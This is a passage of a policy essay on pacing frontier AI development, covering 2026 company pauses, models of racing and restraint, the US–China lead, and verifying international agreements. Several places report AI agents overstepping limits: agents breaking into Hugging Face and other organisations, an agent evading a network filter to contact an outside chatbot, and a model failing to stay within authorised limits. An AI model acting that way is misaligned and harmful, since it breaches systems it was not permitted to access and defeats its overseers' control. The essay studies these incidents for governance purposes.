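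OpenAI has since provided evidence for both sides. It paused training in September although no law required it to, which supports Huang's belief that companies will stop when they have to. But it then asked for common standards, because pausing alone had put it at a disadvantage. By his own rule, Huang should change his mind if companies lose control and carry on anyway, or if they often fail to notice that they have lost it. Supporters of binding limits should be less insistent if companies keep pausing promptly and fixing the fault, even when their rivals don't pause.

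### Cures and growth

Huang's appeal to prosperity is part of a broader objection that delay harms people whom AI could have helped. IFP takes this objection seriously, and Bostrom has tried to count the lives at stake.

Supporters of pacing have two good replies. The first is that a slowdown need not reduce the use of AI. If a company that gives customers 45% of its compute moves another 10% of the total from research to them, customers get 22% more service at once, although better models arrive later. The wait may not be very long, since HuffPost Greece's *CEO της Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that progress would still look fast.

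The second reply is that accidents also destroy benefits. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, argue that AI's value will depend on how much benefit remains after the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

Neither reply eliminates the loss. If hospitals are years behind what existing models can do, a better model that arrives a year late may make little difference to today's patients. But if a cure needs abilities that only the next model will have, delaying that model by a year also delays the cure by a year, because the several years of trials start later. The objection is stronger the more medical advances come from the newest models rather than from wider use of older ones.

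### Protecting the leaders

Some critics suspect the leading companies of wanting limits that would keep them in the lead. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier, and that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing before a stock-market listing. He chooses to take Amodei at his word, but quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Large companies can pay for evaluators, auditors and safety cases more easily than small ones.

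A limit that applies only near the frontier should help challengers catch up. Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader, and a rule halves the leader's rate of progress but not the challenger's. The challenger gains half a month every month and catches up in a year. The leaders would benefit if the rule covered everyone, if they alone could afford to comply, or if they helped to write it. Watching whether smaller developers keep closing the gap after a rule takes effect would test the objection that limits favor the leaders.

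A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, or monitor how they use it. Any rule that requires developers to be able to shut down their models would therefore in effect forbid the release of open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that restricting useful tools to stop a few criminals can cut off everyone else, and researchers outside the big companies would be among the first to lose access.

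IFP estimates that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, so a limit on only the most capable models would not affect them at first. If the limit were a fixed capability threshold, open-weight models would reach it about eight months after the leading models did. IFP also cites research showing that developers can remove a very small part of a model's training data, such as texts on making viruses more dangerous, and make the model weak in that field without making it worse at anything else. Nobody yet has a reliable way to stop other people from training the missing skill back in. If someone finds one, governments will have much less reason to restrict open weights.

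## Can one company or one country slow down alone?

Much of the opposition to pacing comes from the fear that whoever slows down will lose the lead to someone who doesn't. Two companies stopped parts of their own work in 2026, so companies have some experience to draw on.

### Four pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without a law or agreement requiring it. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The Press Trust of India reported the details of OpenAI's September pause, and UA.News and WPXI covered the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November.

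| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra still began reaching customers on 3 September | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Two weeks of training, and more for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks, and external tests of hacking skill | Claude Fable 5.1 still came out on 1 September | Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks of that training |
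| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | A competitive disadvantage, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Safety concerns | At least six weeks' delay to the next model |

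The Associated Press gave a different reason for OpenAI's September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A company on its own can therefore stop some of its work, at least for a few weeks when something has gone wrong. Slowing down for a year would be harder while its models seemed to be working properly and its competitors kept going.

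In his paper on prizes and shared hazard, Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the market by 2.5. Under this assumption, if one of three equal companies delayed alone for six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 31%. If it delayed for a year, its chance would fall to 17%. Nobody has measured the 2.5 figure, but the difference between these results may help explain why companies have accepted short pauses and want common rules for longer ones.

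### When two companies would slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to full. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a company developing at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face a risk that may grow as the gap widens, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until the threshold catches up.

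The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × *α*

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. A company's profit grows at rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival develops at full speed.

If *α* is 10% a year, *β* is 6% and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 2% and 5% a year. The table applies to a hazard that is constant above the threshold. For a rising hazard, Fudenberg and Koh calculate the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

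| Hazard while racing | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Both race | If both race, profits grow two percentage points faster than if both pace, which outweighs the danger |
| 2% to 5% a year | Both race or both pace | Both do better if both pace, but a company that slows while its rival races gives up five points of growth |
| Above 5% a year | Both pace | Slowing down pays even if the rival keeps racing |

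In the middle case, each company paces because it expects the other to pace, and would start racing if the other did. One company cannot bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing too. The companies' situation resembles the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes between countries.

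Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader waits while the company behind it races until it catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing even when the hazard is high, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a company that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. But the cutoffs rise if profits respond more strongly to capability. If *α* and *β* were ten times as large, companies would pace whatever their rivals did only if the hazard exceeded 50% a year. Voluntary restraint is therefore least likely when each new model wins many customers.

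The companies in this game consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for companies that also cared about harm to everyone else.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company sees its rival's models only after release. If models stay internal for six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a company that secretly races can gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it has already lost ground.

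If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, companies race however short the delay, and if it is above the upper one, they keep pacing however long the delay. Between the cutoffs, they keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 8% a year, the equations give a maximum delay of about six years if the hazard is 3% but only about seven months if it is 2.1%. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is barely worthwhile for the companies.

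Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators. Admitting evaluators before its rivals did may therefore help Anthropic persuade them to slow down, as well as making its own work safer.

### What one company's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, three companies each choose a share of compute for capability research and keep it fixed throughout the takeoff, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

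A company bears only a third of the danger it adds, and its rivals bear the rest, but it keeps all the advantage of finishing early. With Gan's numbers, it accepts another month's delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the same delay.

| Who slows down | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe |
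|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company, to 5% research | 44% | 65% |
| One company, to 0.06% research | 35% | 57% |
| All three, to 5% research | 5% | 40% |
| All three, to 0.06% research | 0.06% | 6% |

When one company almost stops, its rivals slow down somewhat, because each is more likely to win and has less to gain from extra speed. Even so, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under a rule for all three companies. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might speed up instead.

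Gan applies the model to the voluntary White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by board committees, but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the companies in his model would raise research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. A rule on research shares would address speed directly, but it would raise competition-law questions. Gan suggests distinguishing such standards from agreements on prices or output.

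Gan assumes that companies would race towards a 75% chance of catastrophe and works out how strongly the prize must attract them for that to happen, so his model is not evidence about whether they really would. No strength of attraction produces the racing speed he assumes if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

Fudenberg and Koh's game suggests how strong that attraction would have to be. A 75% chance over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year. If safety advances at half of full speed, a company would keep racing against a rival that is also racing only if a year of progress multiplied its profits more than sixfold. Companies that race today may expect enormous profits, or they may simply think the danger is much lower.

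### Whether China would take the lead

The best-known objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

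A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk examines how much an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. It suggests adding roughly two months to that gap, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

Two estimates suggest that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not follow American work closely. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap is six to seven months now and would be 13 to 14 without American help.

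ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Besides distilling models, Chinese companies can copy efficient methods that others have proved, steal secrets, and buy training data and practice tasks a few months after American companies do, for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects drafting is worth somewhat more than six and a half months.

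### Limits on inputs and delays to release

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American policy. The first limits inputs and methods, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research. It would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute delays progress less than one might expect.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose. If a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, halving American research compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. AI Futures Project's floors could cut research from 50% of a company's compute to 5%, a tenfold reduction that would shorten the lead by nearly 11 months. The United States would still be ahead, because drafting cannot carry a follower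 past the leader, but it would have only about two months to correct a mistake. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more convincing for moderate limits than for severe ones.

The second policy makes companies wait longer before releasing models but doesn't slow development. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same, or perhaps widen.

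The effect of both policies depends on how much Chinese companies can still copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding ability from being copied, because customers can still see what the model does and test the code it writes.

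### What chip controls add

The American government has begun to restrict the renting of advanced chips abroad, one of the routes IFP wants to close. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case whether to grant it.

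The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects its major releases to come at least a year apart instead of six months if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a person who knows its operations. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already late with its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the new US rule could delay it into 2027. These accounts come from anonymous sources and appeared when the rule was about a week old.

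Chip controls and safeguards against distillation affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards are likely to affect some Chinese companies sooner, because they hamper the later training used to update existing models. Limits on rented computing would mainly hamper the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates the resulting gap at up to nine months.

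The controls may become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.AI and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply.

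### The case for starting at home

AI Futures Project would start pacing in the United States even if China did not follow. One reason is that China might decide to regulate too, because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it did not, the experience would still help the United States negotiate and run a later agreement. And if China were about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again.

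AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the United States' lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined government. If they built superhuman AI before improving their security, China might steal it soon after. Slowing capability research while quickly improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives.

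The AI Futures Project estimates that China could need a year to catch up with the United States if the United States halted AI development, even though the American lead is only four to eight months. Gan explains the difference in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

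Gan chose his model's parameters to match AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would catch up in a year, so the model does not confirm that estimate. In the model, catching up in a year requires copying to account for 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower's own research to be only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. The sixteenfold compute advantage that IFP reports would give China about 6% of the leader's compute. In the closest case Gan tests, which corresponds to about 7%, the follower catches up in nine months instead of twelve.

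### How much lead is enough

An estimate of the lead helps only if someone decides how much of it to give up. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies themselves seem to imply a larger lead is always better.

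She attributes this to anxiety as much as to evidence. People who know that Chinese models are behind on benchmarks may still worry about an advantage that benchmarks miss. She thinks many popular claims about Chinese advantages confuse ambitions with achievements, or resources with useful capabilities. If she is right, better chip controls will not by themselves make Americans willing to slow down. A government could reduce this problem by announcing in advance when it will pace development. For example, it could say that it will begin pacing once the lead reaches nine months and stop pacing if the lead falls below four.

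### What China might do

Few sources offer direct evidence of how China would respond to an American slowdown. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. The Global Times's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that China would not slow down.

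A better test may come when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.AI, said in June that China would have a model at that level before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the Chinese government will then license such models, restrict access to them or let them spread. If the government restricts them for its own reasons, that would weaken the argument that China will never hold back, but restricting release alone would not show that China was willing to slow research.

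### What inspectors would have to find out

An agreement between rivals needs verification. At a minimum, inspectors must confirm that owners are using their declared chips as they claim, look for undeclared chips ("dark compute"), and detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

Cooperation between companies is easier to check, because a government can send auditors and protect whistleblowers. A country can interfere with its own data centres and supply chains, so its rival needs evidence that is harder to fake. AI Futures Project discusses several methods:

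- Embedded auditors could check companies in both countries, as they would under domestic rules, but the United States and China might struggle to agree on who the auditors should be.
- Attestations from protected hardware can show what software a chip ran. A company would find these difficult to fake without physically tampering with its own data centre, but a government might do exactly that.
- Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a computation followed a rule without revealing the computation itself.
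- Network taps record the traffic between machines and could help to show whether chips are serving customers or training a model. They could also expose customers' private data unless engineers add protections.
- Equipment added to existing chips could restrict them to inference. This would make an international agreement cheaper, because neither country would have to switch off most of its chips.
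- AI auditors could examine secret material, report only the result, and then have their memories wiped.

Most of these methods apply to declared chips, so a country might satisfy inspectors at its declared sites and still train a model somewhere else. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to count chips and trace where they went, as in the halt agreement MIRI proposes.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

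A pause would become less safe over time even if both countries complied fully. In Gan's model, they stop capability research but keep adding chips. The leader's capability lead stays the same, but the follower could close it faster if it broke the agreement, because it would have more chips than when the pause began.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. He scores the outcomes for each country: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If monitors catch a country cheating in time, both return to racing and score 1.0. At a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth no more than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

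As the follower's catch-up time shortens, inspectors have less time to achieve the same 32% chance, so monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
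| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation would never begin. If each country needed two months to restart its research after catching the other cheating, cooperation would end after about 11 months. If the follower made a verified commitment to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would last about 25 months, because the pause would be safer and so more valuable to both.

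Catch-up time falls because compute grows, and the fall is nearly the same if Gan assumes a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18. The 19-month figure, however, depends on scores and monitoring costs that he chose for illustration, and on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first.

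The result may also be too optimistic, because a 32% chance of being caught leaves a 68% chance that cheating works. Reducing that 68% to 10% would require six times as much monitoring at the start and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. And if China's own research is stronger than Gan assumes, as IFP's compute estimate suggests, the agreement would last about eight months instead of 19.

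These problems would be smaller if the agreement also limited the growth of compute. Catch-up time would then not shrink during the pause, unless either country found a way to do the same research with fewer chips.

### Which measures work if a rival races

Gan also compares the leader's options for acting alone while the follower races. The results depend heavily on what happens after the first country completes its takeoff. In one version, that takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps because the first country can then defend everyone. In the other, the second country still completes its own dangerous takeoff.

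| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors, with 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 2.5% for research, with the usual 5% for safety | 57% | 83% |
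| Compute floors, with 0.85% for research and 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If whoever finishes first ends the danger, a pause used for safety research does best, and the lag and the risk ceiling do worse than racing. Both lower the risk from the leader's own models, but they slow the leader late in the takeoff. The follower then catches up when models are most dangerous, so the world has two dangerous programmes instead of one. Floors slow the leader earlier, when a small lead matters less.

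If both takeoffs run to completion, the pause loses most of its advantage, and the slowest floors do best. But with a floor of 0.85% for research, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, which leaves the leader no margin for error.

Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. For floors with 7.7% of compute for research, this assumption gives a 90% chance of catastrophe if both takeoffs run to completion. If the follower learned as fast as the leader, the chance would fall to 51%. If the follower still learned at half the leader's speed but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 35%.

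These percentages are all based on AI Futures Project's illustrative 18-month takeoff and 75% risk, and Gan does not claim that the ranking holds in every case. With a 36-month takeoff, the best time for the leader to pause alone moves from the start to about 15 months in, and the chance of catastrophe with the best pause rises from 29% to 49%. The explanation of why late slowdowns are risky is more useful than the exact ranking.

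### How beliefs about a rival change the target

Someone who expects China to keep racing should therefore be cautious about a research-model lag, even if they like its effect on a fast takeoff. The lag slows American companies most when their models are most capable, which is a bad time for a rival to catch up. Compute floors or an early pause carry less of this risk. If they came to expect a verified agreement, the lag would be more appealing, because both countries would slow down when their models are most capable.

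The effect of slowing down alone also depends on how Chinese companies make progress. As long as they copy much of their work from American companies, limits on American research slow them too, and better security gives American companies more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds about three months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds a little over one month. If Chinese companies stopped relying on American models, slowing American research would no longer slow them much, and chip controls or an agreement about chips would matter more.

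Stopping distillation therefore makes the American lead larger, which leaves more time for a slowdown. But an American slowdown uses up that lead faster once Chinese companies can no longer copy American models.

Someone who worries more about China building dangerous AI than about China winning the AI race has a stronger reason to share safety research. AI Futures Project's safety floor would already require companies to publish most of it, though findings that also improve capability could help a rival catch up.

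Companies face the same choice. A company that thinks its rivals would pace if they could trust it can invite evaluators and show that it is not racing in secret. One that expects rivals to race regardless has more reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. If the companies also think the danger is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, they will not slow down even if they are open with each other, and a government that considers the danger greater would have to set the pace itself.

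## How do research agendas help people argue over which measures to support?

A government that wants to set the pace of AI development has to choose a measure, then win over legislators, companies and voters who disagree about what the danger is. Research agendas could help with this, but they organise the options in very different ways, so the options a reader notices depend partly on which agenda they read.

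### Ways to organise the problem

AI Futures Project starts from what each measure acts on, so a reader can compare its options directly. Gan expands its four options to six rules by adding a pause that moves the freed compute to safety research and a floor that takes compute for safety only from customers. For each rule, he notes what an inspector would have to confirm. Under a research-model lag, the inspector has to know which model the researchers use, and under compute floors, how the company classifies its compute. A legislator who doubts that an inspector could confirm this can reject that option.

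IFP starts from what the government could prepare. This approach suits an official with a budget to spend next year, whatever she thinks of pacing, but it leaves open which research to limit.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort about 400 questions by how governments might respond to advanced AI. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher both work at MIRI, which published its draft treaty six months later. They describe four scenarios:

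- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop frontier AI on demand, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: companies carry on much as they do now, with little government involvement.
- Threat of Sabotage: AI develops slowly because countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

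They then rate how much of each major risk a scenario involves.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt has the lowest rating, or ties for it, in every column. Anyone who accepts the ratings should therefore prefer it, whichever of the four risks they fear most. Anyone defending another scenario has to dispute a rating or point to something the table doesn't rate. Barnett and Scher say a halt would delay AI's benefits and be hard to implement, but they rate neither drawback. The ratings are their own judgement, and they say they favour the halt.

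Scenarios also show when two sensible measures conflict. Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage works only if companies' security keeps models away from terrorists but still allows rival governments to see inside and interfere. Better protection against theft, which both IFP and AI Futures Project want, could make that balance less stable. But scenarios are less useful for choosing between a compute floor and a research-model lag, because the United States could adopt either without changing scenario.

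People can also start by asking about a measure's side effects. Does it slow careful companies more than careless ones? Does the extra time come late, when researchers have powerful models to study? Does it bring more competitors close to the frontier, or let companies store up progress for a sudden jump? When a careful company pauses alone, for example, its careless competitors keep going. If all companies published less of their capability research, progress would slow both now and later, with less risk of a jump. A measure often does well on some of these questions and badly on others, so somebody still has to decide which side effect matters most.

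*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines who has the authority to stop a company. It does not address which measure to choose or try to define how fast is too fast.

| Agenda | Organised by | Most useful for deciding | Less useful for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | What a measure acts on | Which limit suits a particular fear about takeoff | What to do about jobs |
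| IFP | What the government could prepare | What to fund now | Which research to limit |
| Barnett and Scher | How countries respond to advanced AI | Whether to seek an agreement with rivals | Which domestic limit to adopt |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Who has authority | Whether anyone could make a company stop | How fast is too fast |

### How one answer can change the choice

One of Barnett and Scher's questions is what follows if models become more capable by using more compute while they work on a problem. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, which the research organisation Forethought (2026) published in November, gives a partial answer.

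A developer might train a model on tasks where it writes at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The first reasoning models improved little when they wrote more than they had in training. Tillman thinks some newer models keep improving at a million tokens or more, though perhaps only in some fields. If so, a company could use 10^24 FLOP on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient training method, without having used that much on each of many training problems.

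If Tillman is right, a cap on training compute misses an important source of capability. A cap on capability would still cover it, but only if testers used as much compute on each task as a determined user might. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would cover research of this kind without any tests. A legislator could therefore switch measures because of a technical finding, without changing her goals. Tillman adds that outsiders can't usually see how much compute a company used on each task in training, which is a reason to make companies disclose it.

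### Separating facts from values

An agenda can also make opponents say exactly what they reject. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, make this easier by splitting the case for the July statement into three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. Evidence can in principle settle the first claim and much of the second, but the third also depends on what people are willing to give up. Someone who says only that he is against pacing might reject any of the three, and new benchmark results would be relevant to only some of these objections.

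### Three legislators and one bill

Three imaginary members of Congress are considering a three-part bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. It would also impose a nine-month research-model lag and ban new data centres.

Ames expects companies to automate AI research within two years and fears they will lose control of it. Brandt doubts there will be a takeoff, but her voters worry about their jobs and electricity bills. Cole wants economic growth and thinks China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. Each scores the three parts from −5 to 5.

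| | Reporting duty | Research-model lag | Data-centre ban | Whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Brandt | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Cole | 1 | −3 | −4 | −6 |

If they vote on the whole bill, it passes two to one, although two of the three oppose the data-centre ban. Ames accepts the ban because she wants the lag. If they vote on each part separately, the reporting duty passes unanimously, the ban fails two to one, and the vote on the lag is tied, with Brandt abstaining.

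Ames and Brandt both want to slow AI, but Ames wants to slow research inside companies, and Brandt wants to slow what happens outside them. Once they see this, Ames can offer Brandt something else. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses better data on AI and employment, and whether to subsidise the hiring of junior staff. If Ames backed such a subsidy, Brandt might vote for the lag without the ban, and the lag would pass.

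Cole's objection to the lag rests mostly on a prediction about China. The bill could partly address it by starting the lag only after outside assessors find that research is accelerating at several companies, and by suspending it if the American lead falls below an agreed number of months. He might then raise his score to zero. Conditions like these would not settle the dispute between Ames and Brandt over data centres. Even if they agreed about every effect of the ban, they would still disagree about whether slower adoption is good, as Brandt thinks, or bad, as Ames does.

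A real data-centre bill is harder to score. A comment on the blog post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes Senator Sanders's summary of his moratorium bill, which would also ban exports of advanced American chips to any country without laws that protect humanity, workers and the environment from AI. Cole might like this if he thinks only of China, but less so if it also covered allies that had not passed such laws.

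### Agreeing on triggers before a crisis

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as an example of designing a stop while calm rather than in a panic. IFP's illustrative thresholds have the same purpose.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies publish how long they take to build a model and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company builds a model every 60 days, and one team of evaluators needs 90 days to check each of them. In 360 days, the company builds six models and the evaluators can check four. A law could require the company to wait whenever a backlog appears. This would tie the delay to the evaluators' work, while a fixed wait of 60 or 90 days might be too short one year and unnecessary the next. The company could shorten its wait by helping evaluators work faster, but it might also press them to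 check less.

Some triggers loosen a rule. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Cole's condition about the American lead has the same weakness, because one careless rival can end everyone's restraint. But a legislature would have debated Cole's condition in public, and could require officials to publish their estimate of the lead.

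### Showing who gains

Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics, Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. An opinion writer in The Brussels Times (*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*) calls the split between supporters and opponents of Amodei's essay "commercial as much as philosophical". A slowdown that applied only to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, while one that also bound China would preserve their lead.

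Who gains and who loses varies so much between measures that a general charge of self-interest explains little. A research-model lag costs a company less if most of its income comes from models it has already released. A ban on new data centres could make existing ones more valuable, so a company that had already built many might welcome it. Export controls help American developers but cost chipmakers sales. With a list of separate measures, a legislator can ask who profits from each one, and can trust a company's argument for a measure more if that measure would hurt the company.

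### Where the contest stands

The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort, but President Trump has refused to slow development. Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord the same week. The accord fits his refusal because a company can comply with it without slowing development.

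Two months later, Amodei published his five principles for a law. OpenAI's post on the same day did not say what role the government would have in setting or enforcing the company's proposed limits on capability. A supporter of both companies' proposals would still have to decide whether Congress needs to act.

Leicht (2026) doubted that politicians would support a pause, in a March essay subtitled "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics". According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he argues that AI is developing in unusually good conditions, with little compute overhang, several competing developers, and democracies in control of the chip supply, and that a pause would give up these conditions for unknown ones. He also expected a pause to appeal only to the radical wings of both parties, which would leave out measures that matter for catastrophic risk, such as limits on internal use.

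The first half of this argument has the same weakness as the dice comparison that Amodei rejects, because people may use the extra time to improve the odds. The political half has held up better. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how popular anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the programme, Sanders and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan ended up on the same side. Such a coalition might pass a data-centre ban more easily than a research-model lag.

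Leicht distinguishes a pause from a coordinated slowdown, which he told ChinaTalk might work. Before the midterm elections, he expected the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to feel it had to act. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. If both claims are right, Congress will be in a hurry, and measures already worked out in detail will have an advantage.

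### What the polls can tell a legislator

Three polls have each found a majority of about two-thirds of Americans, on different matters:

- 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds think AI is moving too fast, across the political spectrum.
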